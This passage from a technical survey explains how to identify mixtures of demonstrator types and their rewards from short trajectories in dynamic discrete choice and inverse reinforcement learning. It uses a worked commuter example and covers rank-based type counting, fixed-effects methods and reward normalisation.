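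The method works if three conditions hold. Every type must start in x with positive probability. The types' round-trip probabilities, together with a column of ones, must form an invertible matrix. There must also be some next state that every type can reach from x, with a different probability for each type. With r combined states there are up to r such round trips, so the method can separate up to r + 1 types. Two actions and two situations, for example, give four combined states and allow five types, the number in Kasahara and Shimotsu's example. Longer panels, which their Proposition 7 covers, can separate more types because they allow longer round trips. With eight observations, a person can pass through two other states before returning.

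The conditioning uses up data quickly. If four combined states were equally likely at every step, only one sequence in 64 would be at a given anchor in periods 1, 3 and 5. Some anchors are impossible; for example, a bus engine that has run 50,000 miles won't return to that mileage two months later.

### Types in a different order each time

Proposition 6 recovers how each type behaves after leaving one anchor. To obtain whole policies, the observer has to repeat the procedure with every state as the anchor. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, point out that this step has a gap, because each repetition recovers the types in an arbitrary order and the argument does not ensure that the orders agree.

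A third city has two types of commuter. Alternators take the train with probability 0.8 after a day in the car and 0.3 after a day on the train. For habitual commuters, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. With the car as the anchor, the observer learns that one type takes the train the next day with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. With the train as the anchor, the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. If the observer mistakenly pairs 0.8 with 0.7 and 0.2 with 0.3, the types appear to differ in whether they like trains or cars, when they actually differ in whether they tend to alternate or repeat the previous day's choice.

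Type shares can't be used to match the pieces from different repetitions that belong to the same type. Each repetition gives αₘρₘ(x), the fraction of all demonstrators who belong to type m and start at the anchor, and a type can be the larger group among those who start in one state but the smaller group among those who start in another. With M types and r states, there are (M!)^(r−1) ways to match the pieces, or about 1.7 million for five types and four states.

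Renumbering the types in a mixture is harmless when the numbering changes in the same way in every state. Here the renumbering differs from state to state, which changes the transition probabilities, the starting distributions and the type shares. Higgins and Jochmans list six papers, published or circulated between 2011 and 2021, that rely on Kasahara and Shimotsu for identification, and think economists have not generally appreciated the gap in the proof. The objection applies to the proof for dependent behaviour but not to the earlier result for independent decisions, where a single decomposition fixes the order of the types and linear equations then give each type's behaviour in every other state. The objection also doesn't show that the data are insufficient. In the third city, the correct and incorrect pairings predict different frequencies for longer sequences, so a proof that used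 more of those frequencies could close the gap.

### Ordering the types by assumption

Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*, solve the ordering problem with an extra assumption. Their model is more general in one respect, because the hidden variable can change over time, as a worker's beliefs about how well a job suits her change with experience. Hu and Shum need four observations per person if the same transition probabilities apply in every period, and five if they don't.

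Like Kasahara and Shimotsu, they obtain an eigenvalue decomposition for each observed state, with the hidden values in no particular order. They assume that some known summary of what happens next, such as its mean or median, always increases with the hidden variable. Sorting the hidden values by this summary puts them in the same order in every state.

This assumption is natural in some applications. The working paper, Hu and Shum (2008), examines it in John Rust's model of a depot manager who decides each period whether to replace a bus engine. In one version, the hidden variable affects how fast a bus accumulates miles, as road conditions might. A higher value then means a higher median mileage next period, so the ordering is easy to interpret. In a second version, the hidden variable affects only the manager's reward for keeping the old engine, and the method fails before the ordering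 step. After a replacement, next period's mileage has the same distribution whatever the hidden value was, so it provides no information about that value. This version is closer to the usual problem in IRL, where demonstrators face the same dynamics but want different things.

For a finite number of types, the ordering assumption can require the analyst to know the answer in advance. In the third city, let type 1 be the commuters who take the train more often than type 2 after a car day, which is only a choice of label. The analyst must then declare whether type 1 also takes the train more often than type 2 after a train day. If yes, the types are train-lovers and car-lovers; if no, they are alternators and habitual commuters. Higgins and Jochmans describe this as taking a stand on which type's past choices affect it more. When x combines an action with a situation, its values have no natural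 order, so a mean computed from their code numbers depends on how the analyst numbered them.

In this setting, the argument also requires exactly as many observed states as types (r = M), so an analyst with more states must merge some of them and loses information about behaviour within each merged group. For every state x, there must also be two states from which all types can reach both x and some other state. The odds ratio formed by these four transition probabilities must differ between types.

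### A proof that orders the types from the data

Higgins and Jochmans show that four observations are enough without an ordering assumption. Although Kasahara and Shimotsu's round trips work around the dependence between successive steps, Higgins and Jochmans use that dependence to link the states to one another. They make three assumptions:

- *Rank.* Take the people who are in x in the second period, and tabulate their first state against their third. For every x, this r × r table has rank M. In other words, no type's behaviour after x is a weighted combination of the other types' behaviour, and the same is true of how the types arrive at x.
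- *Loops.* For every x and every two types, some path that starts and ends at x has a different probability under one type than under the other. Staying in x for one step counts as a path.
- *Connection.* There is one state x₀ with a path to or from every other state that all types have a positive probability of following.

The rank of an r × r table can't exceed r, so the first assumption implies r ≥ M. The observer can check this assumption directly from the frequencies.

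For the proof, let K_x be the r × M matrix whose column m contains type m's transition probabilities out of x. Let L_x be the matrix whose column m gives, for each possible first state, the probability that a demonstrator belongs to type m, starts there and moves to x. Let D_{x,y} be the diagonal matrix of the kₘ(x,y). The table in the rank assumption, P_x, and the corresponding table P_{x,y} for people who are in x in the second period and in y in the third, are then

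P_x = K_x L_xᵀ

P_{x,y} = K_y D_{x,y} L_xᵀ

where P_{x,y} tabulates the first state against the fourth. The proof takes four steps.

1. *Reduce the tables to M × M matrices.* A singular value decomposition of P_x, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives matrices A_x and B_x such that A_x P_x B_xᵀ is the identity. Applying them to the larger tables gives C_{x,y} = A_y P_{x,y} B_xᵀ, which equals Q_y D_{x,y} Q_x⁻¹, where Q_x = A_x K_x. The observer can compute every C from the data, while the Q's are unknown.
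2. *Go round loops.* Multiplying the C's along a path from x to y and back gives Q_x D_{x,y} D_{y,x} Q_x⁻¹, because the two copies of Q_y cancel. The columns of Q_x are therefore eigenvectors of a known matrix, and the eigenvalues are the types' probabilities of following that loop. The loop assumption ensures that all the loops together determine Q_x, apart from the order and scale of its columns. Two-period frequencies fix the scale. At this point each state still has its own order of types, as in Proposition 6.
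3. *Match the orders.* Now take a path from x₀ to x. Multiplying the C's along it, and removing the Q's found in the second step, would give a diagonal matrix if the types were in the same order at both ends. If they are not, the same entries appear with their rows shuffled. Each column has one entry that isn't zero, and its row shows which type at x is the same as which type at x₀.
4. *Solve for the rest.* With the Q's in a common order, the C's give D_{x,y}, and hence every transition probability. Linear equations then give the starting distributions and the type shares.

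For the third city, the third step means inspecting a 2 × 2 matrix. On the path from car to train, the observer finds [0.8, 0; 0, 0.2] if the two orders agree and [0, 0.2; 0.8, 0] if they don't. In the second case, swapping the labels in the train state corrects the mismatch.

The argument extends to longer memory. If behaviour depends on the last p steps, 3 + p observations are enough under similar assumptions, so two-step memory takes five observations instead of Kasahara and Shimotsu's nine. Longer panels also make it possible to separate more types. For an even number of observations T, the limit is r^((T−2)/2) types, and an odd T has the same limit as T − 1. With four combined states and six observations, the limit is 16 types, compared with five from Proposition 6.

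### Types that differ only in what they want

The three assumptions are easiest to interpret when all types face the same dynamics and differ only in their policies. Higgins and Jochmans work through the case of two types, two actions and two situations. If both situations can follow every combined state, the types' next steps are linearly independent whenever their policies differ in at least one situation. The loop assumption then adds almost nothing. The other half of the rank assumption restricts how people start and arrive.

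Dynamics that differ between types ruled out the earlier method, but here they can make the types easier to separate. In the same example, suppose that one type always moves from a given combined state to the first situation and the other always moves to the second. The types' next steps from that state are linearly independent even if their policies are identical.

The result also covers many deterministic environments, where the method for independent decisions usually fails. In a gridworld, an agent's current square and action determine the next square, but the action it takes there still varies with its type. The next combined state can take only as many values as there are actions, so with four moves, the rank condition allows at most four types to be separated from four observations. The condition fails if all the types act alike in any square, such as one in a corridor. A longer panel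 can fix this, because K_x can then describe several future steps, and types that act alike in the corridor may differ once they leave it. No panel length helps with the two rooms without a door from the previous section, because they violate the connection assumption.

### Three states and two types

An example of Higgins and Jochmans's shows that the assumptions permit quite irregular behaviour. There are three states, and each type has one state that it never leaves:

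| From state | Type 1 goes to 1, 2, 3 | Type 2 goes to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

The two types have different distributions of next states from every state, which makes the distributions linearly independent because there are only two types. The rest of the rank assumption holds if, for example, some members of type 2 start in state 1 and some members of type 1 start in state 2.

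The probability of staying put differs between the types in state 1 (1 for type 1, 0.3 for type 2) and in state 2 (0.1 for type 1, 1 for type 2). In state 3 both types stay with probability 0.2, so the observer needs a longer loop to tell them apart. Going from state 3 to state 1 and back has probability 0.2 × 0 = 0 for type 1 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for type 2. The loop through state 2 has probability 0.12 for type 1 and 0 for type 2. The loop assumption therefore holds in every state. The connection assumption holds with x₀ = 3, because both types can go from state 3 to either other state in one step.

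Analysing the states separately would show that one type never leaves state 1 and one type never leaves state 2, but not whether these are the same type. They must be different types, because nobody ever follows the sequence 1–2–1. If one type were stuck in both states, the other would go from 1 to 2 and back with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The sequence never occurs because type 1 can't leave state 1 and type 2 can't leave state 2. Hu and Shum's method can't be used here, because there are more states than types and state 3 is the only state from which both types can reach state 3.

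The types can therefore still be identified when a state traps one of them. But if a state traps every type, as retirement does in Magnac and Thesmar's model, the rank assumption fails because all types behave identically after reaching that state.

### How well four observations work

To see whether four observations are enough in a realistic sample, Higgins and Jochmans simulated the third city, with 40% alternators and 60% habitual commuters, though they call the states 1 and 2. Each data set had 500 people, whose first states followed their type's long-run frequencies. They estimated the model by maximum likelihood, knowing there were two types, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the mean estimates, with standard deviations across repetitions in brackets.

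| Quantity | True value | Four observations | Five observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternators: train after car | 0.800 | 0.794 (0.058) | 0.800 (0.040) |
| Alternators: train after train | 0.300 | 0.305 (0.048) | 0.301 (0.035) |
| Alternators: train on first day | 0.533 | 0.533 (0.046) | 0.534 (0.042) |
| Habitual: train after car | 0.200 | 0.194 (0.035) | 0.199 (0.024) |
| Habitual: train after train | 0.700 | 0.705 (0.042) | 0.701 (0.029) |
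| Habitual: train on first day | 0.400 | 0.398 (0.036) | 0.399 (0.033) |
| Share of alternators | 0.400 | 0.414 (0.068) | 0.404 (0.046) |

The estimates are centred close to the truth, and errors this size would rarely lead us to confuse alternators with train-lovers. The type share is the least certain quantity. With four observations per person, estimates from about 0.28 to 0.55 would be unsurprising. A fifth observation per person reduces the standard deviation of the estimated share by about a third. Achieving the same reduction with four observations would take roughly 1,100 people instead of 500.

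The simulation is a favourable case, however, because the two types do nearly the opposite of each other, there are only two states, and the model is correct. It shows that four observations can be enough in practice, but gives little indication of how the method would perform with five types that resemble one another.

### Can three observations be enough?

Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2016) studied a similar problem in machine learning in *On Mixtures of Markov Chains*. Their example is a maps app whose users search for a shop, ask for directions or check the traffic without stating their purpose. They showed that sequences of three states can be enough to recover every type's transition probabilities, starting distribution and share of the mixture. An earlier method adapted from hidden Markov models needed sequences of five.

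They too begin with the tables P_x, which record where demonstrators came from and went next when they were in x in the middle period. Each table factors into a part for arrivals and a part for departures, but the factors are known only up to an unknown M × M matrix. To find these matrices, they use the probability that a demonstrator belongs to type m, starts in x and moves to y. This probability appears in two tables, as an arrival in the table for y and as a departure in the table for x. Requiring the two to agree gives a system of linear equations that connects all the states, so the types are in the same order in every state.

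However, this approach needs more states. The proofs of Gupta and colleagues require r ≥ 2M, which Higgins and Jochmans note is necessary for the approach but not sufficient. Four combined states would therefore allow only two types, compared with four types from four observations. When r ≥ 2M, the equations have the required solution for almost all mixtures, but errors in simulations were still relatively high when r was exactly 2M. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees* (Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2023) studies the same algorithm.

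The method also requires that the types not all share the same starting distribution, a condition Gupta and colleagues don't list. Its last decomposition separates types by comparing how often each one starts in one state with how often it starts in another. The limit is in the data as well as the algorithm, because when all types start in the same way, the first state provides no information about type, leaving only two observations, the two transitions that follow. One can then move one type's transition probabilities further from the average, reduce that type's share to compensate, and adjust the other type so that every three-state frequency stays the same. Populations A and B in the previous section differ in this way.

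Such exceptions have measure zero, but an experimenter can easily create one. If people are placed at random in a maze and only their locations are recorded, all types have the same starting distribution. If the record also includes each person's first action, types with different policies will usually have different distributions over the first combined state. With a fourth observation, the types no longer need different starting distributions, as long as their transition probabilities satisfy the rank condition.

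Researchers who can collect three complete runs from each person can also treat the runs as three independent views, as in the previous section. Since the runs show each type's behaviour in all states together, there are no separate orderings of the types to match. This works only if habits don't carry over from one run to the next.

The following table compares how many observations per demonstrator each single-trajectory result requires. As before, r is the number of state-action pairs and |X| is the number of states.

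| How each type behaves | Result | T required | Most types at that T | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices independent, state never changes, two actions | Kasahara and Shimotsu | 2M − 1 | (T + 1)/2 | Types differ in their choice probabilities |
| Choices independent given a changing state, two actions | Kasahara and Shimotsu | 3 | \|X\| + 1 | Same dynamics for all types; every state can follow every action |
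| One-step memory | Kasahara and Shimotsu | 6 | r + 1 | Recovers behaviour after one state at a time, without matching types across states |
| Two-step memory | Kasahara and Shimotsu | 9 | r + 1 | As for one-step memory |
| One-step memory, hidden variable may change | Hu and Shum | 4, or 5 if transition probabilities change over time | exactly r | A known ordering of the types |
| One-step memory | Higgins and Jochmans | 4 | r | Loops that distinguish the types; paths that connect the states |
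| Memory of p steps | Higgins and Jochmans | 3 + p | r | As for one-step memory, suitably extended |
| One-step memory | Gupta and colleagues | 3 | r/2 | Types start differently; holds for almost all mixtures |

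## How many types the data can reveal

So far we have assumed that the number of types, M, is known. Someone with a log of car trips rarely knows it, and a wrong value distorts the estimated rewards. If M is too small, one estimated reward blends people who want different things. If M is too large, several solutions may fit the data equally well.

Counting types takes fewer observations than identifying them. In both population A and population B, 29% of people choose option 1 twice. If everyone were alike and chose option 1 half the time, 25% would choose it twice. Two choices per person are therefore enough to show that there are at least two types, but not to identify them.

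### Reading the number from a rank

Kasahara and Shimotsu generalise this in Proposition 3 of their 2009 article, for choices that are independent given the state. They use the matrix P = L′VL from the eigenvalue method, but include every state instead of a chosen M − 1 of them. With two actions, P has |X| + 1 rows and columns. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the others. Each of the M types adds one term to P, which raises the rank by at most one, so the rank can't exceed M. For populations A and B the matrix is [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.29], which has rank 2. If everyone were alike it would be [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.25], which has rank 1 because the second row is half the first. Two periods of data are enough to compute the rank.

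The rank equals M only if the rows of L are linearly independent. Otherwise it is too low. Suppose a third of drivers turn left with probability 0.8 at junction 1 and 0.2 at junction 2, a third do the opposite, and a third toss a coin at both. Then

P = [1, 0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.31, 0.19; 0.5, 0.19, 0.31]

The last two rows add up to the first, so the rank is 2 although there are three types. Two equally common types with probabilities of about (0.745, 0.255) and (0.255, 0.745) would produce the same matrix. An analyst who settled for two types would overlook the one-third of drivers who have no preference and underestimate how strong the others' preferences are. If the turns have no later consequences and λ = 1, the reward difference at each junction would appear to be 1.07 instead of 1.39.

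A third choice per person doesn't help in this symmetrical example, but a fourth does. At junction 1, 15.8% of people would turn left four times in a row if there were three types, and 15.6% if there were two. The analyst can tabulate the first pair of choices against the second pair, which gives a matrix of rank 3. In general, though, the analyst can't observe L, and so can't tell whether the rank is low because there are few types or because the types are dependent.

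### Counting types that have habits

When behaviour depends on the previous step, the rank of the two-period matrix can exceed the number of types. In the city where all commuters are alike but tend to repeat yesterday's choice, 34% take the train on both days. The matrix is [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.34], which has rank 2 even though there is only one type.

Kasahara and Shimotsu's Proposition 8 avoids this by using round trips. The method selects people who are in the same combined state in periods 1, 3 and 5, and cross-tabulates their states in periods 2 and 4. The two round trips are independent given the type, so the table's rank is again a lower bound on M. This needs five periods of data, one fewer than recovering the types from round trips.

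Higgins and Jochmans need only three periods for their table P_x, which compares where people came from with where they go next. In the city of alternators and habitual commuters, with the shares and starting frequencies of their simulation, 73% of people who drive on days one and two also drive on day three, compared with 40% of those who take the train on day one and drive on day two. If everyone were of the same type, the two figures would be equal, because day one has no further influence once day two is known. In the city with habits but no types, both are 68%.

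Under the rank assumption, the rank of P_x equals M. Fully checking this assumption requires knowing M, since three linearly dependent types might also produce a rank of 2. But it can be partly checked without M, because it implies that P_x has the same rank for every x. For example, if commuters differ after a day in the car but all behave alike after a day on the train, the ranks will be 2 and 1, so the assumption is false and M is at least 2.

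The size of the table also limits the rank, which gives the maximum of r^((T−2)/2) types for an even T. This limit is too high for types that face the same dynamics, have no habits and differ only in what they want. Their action probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so two situations and two actions give four combined states but at most three linearly independent types. The comparison table shows both limits for a choice between two actions.

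| Situations | Combined states (r) | General limit: T = 4, 6, 8 | Same dynamics, no habits: T = 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4, 16, 64 | 3, 6, 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 6, 36, 216 | 4, 10, 20 |

If the rank reaches the limit, there may be any number of further types.

### Testing for one more type

In a finite sample, chance variation gives almost every matrix full rank. For the three types of driver, the matrix used to detect the third type has a determinant of about 0.0001, which is close to the value of zero it would have if there were only two types. The analyst therefore needs a statistical test of whether an apparent extra type is more than noise.

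In *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models*, Hao and Kasahara (2025) develop a test for the number of types in panels with continuous outcomes. They fit a model with M₀ types and another with M₀ + 1, and compare the likelihoods. If the larger model fits significantly better, they add a type and repeat the test.

The standard theory for comparing likelihoods fails here because an extra type can have a share of zero, which makes its behaviour arbitrary, or copy an existing type, which makes the split between the two arbitrary. When outcomes follow a normal distribution, the likelihood can also grow without limit as the variance of one type shrinks to zero. Hao and Kasahara therefore bound the variances and type shares. They find that observing each unit repeatedly removes another difficulty, which affects normal mixtures with one observation per unit.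 If the true number of types is M₀, their test statistic behaves in large samples like the largest of M₀ random variables.

They also compare two common shortcuts that score each model by its fit minus a penalty for its number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty grows with sample size, selects the right number of types in large samples, but the Akaike criterion (AIC), whose penalty per parameter is fixed, does not.

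A likelihood test can estimate the number of types, where the rank gives only a lower bound, but it must assume the form of each type's behaviour. Hao and Kasahara assume a regression with normal errors or a mixture of normal errors. They applied the method to Chilean manufacturing plants and found several production technologies within narrowly defined industries. Their theorems don't directly cover demonstrators who choose among a few actions. Hao and Kasahara keep the rank test, which makes no assumption about the form of behaviour, to estimate a lower bound.

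### When people differ continuously

There may be no correct number of types. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options, and their probabilities of choosing option 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With three choices per person, this population produces exactly the same data as two equally common types with probabilities 0.21 and 0.79, so everyone seems to have a preference of strength 1.32 one way or the other. With five choices, it matches three types with probabilities 0.11, 0.5 and 0.89, which make up 28%, 44% and 28% of people. The largest group now seems indifferent, and the other two have preferences of strength 2.06 in opposite directions. Every two additional choices per person add another type. An analyst could easily mistake these groups for real ones, since they fit the data perfectly.

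Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, shows that four observations per person can nevertheless identify a continuous distribution of preferences. In place of a finite number of types, he restricts the form of the reward and the way situations vary. For people with no fixed end to their decisions, the main conditions are:

- The temporary influences on choice follow the Gumbel distribution, and the analyst knows the discount factor.
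- One action has a reward of zero in every state. The reward of any other action is a weighted sum of observed features, in which one weight varies between people and the rest are common to all.
- Everyone faces the same transition probabilities, which change smoothly with the state.
- The features include enough continuously varying quantities. A yes/no choice needs two, such as earnings and hours worked.
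- The features with common weights affect the reward, and do so differently for different actions.

These conditions ensure that two different distributions of the personal weight can't give the same average choice probabilities in every situation. In a choice without later consequences, the log-odds of acting are bx + cz, where b is the personal weight and c the common one. For each x and z, the probability of acting is an S-shaped curve in b, whose steepness depends on x and whose position depends on cz. Combinations of such curves can approximate any reasonable function of b, a fact that Bunting takes from the theory of neural networks. If c were zero, every curve would be centred at b = 0. A population where everyone has b = 0 would then act half the time in every situation, and so would one split equally between b = 1 and b = −1.

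The features need to vary only over a small range, because the curves are smooth enough for a short stretch to determine the whole. Not every state has to be able to follow every action. But the personal weight has to apply to something that varies. A fixed liking for trains, whatever the price or travel time, doesn't qualify unless in some situations the choice has no effect on what happens next. Bunting can also allow fixed likings when the decisions have a known end, such as retirement at the end of a career, and the data include the last decision. Two periods can then be enough, because there is no future left to consider at the last decision, but this requires a further condition that is harder to interpret.

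The same restrictions make it possible to count the types if there are finitely many. Bunting shows that, with three observations per person, the rank then equals the number of types, even if no upper limit on that number is known in advance. Continuous variation in the situation removes the limit set by the size of the table, and the form of the reward prevents one type from behaving everywhere like a mixture of others.

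Bunting applied his approach to 3,084 women's decisions about whether to work, using a grid of 71 possible values for the weight on earnings. The estimated weights had a mean of 3.17 and a standard deviation of 1.43. Letting this weight vary between women, instead of using a single value, also changed the weights they had in common. The estimated effect of having children on the appeal of work fell from 0.35 to 0.05, and that of education rose from −0.05 to 0.33. The estimate put positive probability on 48 grid points, but the grid only approximates a continuous distribution, so these points don't represent 48 types of worker.

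### Leaving the types out

Bunting's theorem doesn't cover commuters with habits, because it excludes models in which yesterday's choice affects today's reward. Fixed-effects methods do cover them, but estimate only the parameters that everyone shares, not the distribution of preferences. They do this by comparing records in which personal preferences cancel out.

Suppose a commuter's log-odds of taking the train are η after a day in the car and η + κ after a day on the train. The liking for trains, η, can vary between people in any way, but the strength of habit, κ, is the same for everyone. Among people who drove yesterday, two possible records of the next three days are car–train–train and train–car–train. Both contain two train days and end on the train, but the train days are consecutive only in the first. For any η, the first record is e^κ times as likely as the second, so the same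 ratio holds in the population. The ratio is 1 in the city where people differ but have no habits, and 4.5 in the city where everyone tends to repeat yesterday's choice. A ratio of 4.5 gives κ = 1.5, or 0.75 for each switch.

Economists had long used this comparison for people who ignore the future. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) extends it to people who plan ahead. If yesterday's choice is the only thing carried over, the value of tomorrow depends on today's choice but not on yesterday's. It therefore becomes part of η and cancels, even if people differ in their discount factors. The method had seemed to be ruled out because the value of the future depends on a person's preferences in a complicated way. When the reward also depends on how long someone has stuck with a choice, some parameters that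 are identifiable for short-sighted people are not identifiable for those who plan ahead.

Aguirregabiria (2022), in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, applies the method to shoppers. Each household has its own preference for each brand, and the analyst wants to know the cost of switching brands, how a product's value declines after purchase, and the effect of prices. Four purchases per household are enough to identify these three things if prices have a lasting component as well as temporary promotions. The method also avoids computing the value of the future, which would be slow with many brands. Its main advantage is robustness. Aguirregabiria cites simulations by other economists in which wrong assumptions about how preferences relate to households' first recorded purchases led to errors of more than twice the true value, even with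 three or four years of data.

However, this method discards most of the information about each group's reward. It can show that switching lowers a commuter's reward by 0.75, but not whether half the city prefers the train, how strong that preference is, or who would be worse off if the line closed. Some average effects of a change are still identifiable, but the distribution of preferences is not.

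The method also fails if the types differ in the parameter it assumes they share. Alternators have κ = −2.23 and habitual commuters have κ = +2.23. Comparing the same two records in their city would give κ = −0.58, a mild dislike of repetition that describes neither group.

Fixed effects can still help an analyst who wants types. If everyone shares the same κ, the comparison recovers it whatever the distribution of preferences. If a model with two or three types then gives a clearly different κ, its distribution of preferences must be wrong, perhaps because it has too few types. Aguirregabiria and colleagues propose a test of this kind of model along with their estimator.

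## From a type's policy to its reward

After separating the types, the observer still has to turn each policy πₘ into a reward. Suppose for now that the observer knows the policy exactly, along with the temperature λ, the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

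The observer knows the first term but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function V of the state, the formula gives a reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and V is its value function. The formula makes Q(s,a) equal to λ log π(a|s) + V(s). Then λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals V(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s), and the second term is zero because the probabilities sum to one. V therefore satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and that equation has only one solution when γ < 1.

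Changing from one choice of V to another is reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up the training of machines. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. The γΦ(s') added on moving to s' cancels with the Φ(s') subtracted one step later, because the later term is discounted by γ. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change the starting state s₀. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves exactly the same freedom in the choice of reward as a soft-optimal one.

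Economists found the same ambiguity independently. John Rust described the transformation in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 how an assumption can remove the ambiguity. If the analyst fixes the reward of one action in every state, the policy determines the rewards of all the other actions. Setting that fixed reward to zero is called normalisation. It gives one equation per state, which is just enough to solve for V.

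### Two explanations of the same commuters

In the earlier example of the city, alternators take the train with probability 0.8 after a day in the car and 0.3 after a day on the train. Habitual commuters take it with probability 0.2 after a day in the car and 0.7 after a day on the train. The state is yesterday's transport and the action is today's, so today's action becomes tomorrow's state. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 for both types.

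Let D be V(train) − V(car), the extra value of starting a day after taking the train rather than the car the day before. By the inversion formula, the immediate advantage of the train (its reward today minus the car's) is the log-odds of taking it minus 0.9D. Each of the two types has its own D, and the data do not determine either value.

One analyst sets the reward of driving to zero in both states. This makes D equal to −1.25 for alternators and 0.98 for habitual commuters. Alternators then get 2.51 from taking the train after a car day and 0.28 after a train day, while habitual commuters get −2.27 and −0.04. Another analyst instead sets the reward of taking the train to zero. Alternators then get −0.50 from driving after a car day and 1.73 after a train day, while habitual commuters get 0.26 and −1.97. Each analyst's rewards reproduce both policies exactly.

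The table gives the immediate advantage of the train under each normalisation. Its last row sets V to the same number in every state. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods implicitly do something similar, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

| Normalisation | Alternators, after car | Alternators, after train | Habitual, after car | Habitual, after train |
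|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving earns 0 | 2.51 | 0.28 | −2.27 | −0.04 |
| The train earns 0 | 0.50 | −1.73 | −0.26 | 1.97 |
| V is constant | 1.39 | −0.85 | −1.39 | 0.85 |

The first analyst would report that the types differ by 4.78 after a day in the car but by only 0.32 after a day on the train. The second would report a difference of 0.76 after a car day and 3.70 after a train day. They even disagree about whether alternators who took the train yesterday get more reward from the train or the car today.

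In every row, the train's advantage is 2.23 higher after a car day than after a train day for alternators, and 2.23 lower for habitual commuters. Changing D moves both of a type's entries by the same amount, so the strength of habit does not depend on the normalisation. The fixed-effects methods estimate this same quantity, κ, when it is the same for everyone.

### Normalisation as a comparison between people

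For a single demonstrator, setting one action's reward to zero may look like choosing where a scale begins. With several types, it is also a claim about how they compare. Subtracting the inversion formula for type 2 from that for type 1 gives

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = λ log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) + W(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) W(s')

where W = V₁ − V₂ can be any function of the state. The difference between two types is therefore as ambiguous as the reward of one. By choosing W, an analyst can make the types agree completely about any one action, in every state, and attribute all their differences to the other actions. Setting driving to zero for everyone does exactly this.

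If both types get the same reward from the train and differ only in their reward from driving, normalising the car's reward creates a large difference between the types after car days and hides most of their difference after train days. Using different normalisations for different types is worse, because two groups with identical policies could then appear to want different things. However, types with different policies will have different rewards under any normalisation, as long as they share λ, γ and the transition probabilities.

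The same problem arises in models of firms that enter and leave a market. A firm may pay to enter, pay a fixed cost to operate, and recover something when it leaves. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, notes that applied studies set one of these three amounts to zero. If being in the market corresponds to taking the train, setting the reward of driving to zero means assuming that a firm recovers nothing when it leaves. Industries in which firms recover different amounts would then appear to differ in entry or operating costs.

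### Predictions that survive

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that some predictions can be identified even when the reward can't. A counterfactual is a prediction of what people would do under changed conditions. It doesn't depend on the choice of normalisation if every reward that fits the observed policy leads to the same prediction.

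Adding a known amount to the reward is the simplest case. If two rewards differ by shaping, adding the same amount to both preserves that difference, so they imply the same new policy. Suppose the city pays train passengers a subsidy worth 0.5 per trip. Under both normalisations, the share of alternators taking the train rises from 80% to 85% after a car day and from 30% to 38% after a train day. Habitual commuters respond more strongly, rising from 20% to 38% after a car day and from 70% to 85% after a train day, because each train trip makes the next one more attractive.

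Removing an action also leaves shaping intact, so the observer can work out who would lose most if the train line closed. Everyone would then drive every day. For someone who drove yesterday, the inversion formula puts the loss at −log π(car|car) per day, which is 1.61 for alternators and 0.22 for habitual commuters, whatever the normalisation. (Comparing the two losses assumes that both types have the same temperature.)

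Other predictions depend on the normalisation. A tax that takes 10% of the reward of driving has no effect if the analyst has set that reward to zero. The normalisation also affects predictions for a commuter's last day before moving away, when only the immediate advantage matters. Alternators who took the train the day before would take it again 57% of the time under the first normalisation and 15% under the second.

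*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves that a counterfactual that depends on the normalisation is not identifiable for at least some true rewards. Reporting a single number for it is therefore misleading, even if the number follows correctly from the normalised model. Independence from the normalisation is necessary for identifiability but not sufficient, since a model may be ambiguous in other ways.

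Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that only a narrow set of counterfactuals can be identified exactly in single-agent dynamic models. They study how to find the range of answers that the data allow. Without further assumptions, D can be any number, so any probability is possible on the commuter's last day. If the analyst assumes that D is between −1 and 1, the probability that an alternator takes the train again is between 15% and 51%.

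The survey of dynamic games reports that the effects of additive changes to the reward are identifiable for a single decision-maker but not in games, where other players' behaviour acts like part of each player's environment. If the subsidy makes trains crowded, for example, each commuter's environment changes as well as their reward.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse and Abate treat the question more generally. In their account, the ambiguity is harmless for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also serve that use equally well.

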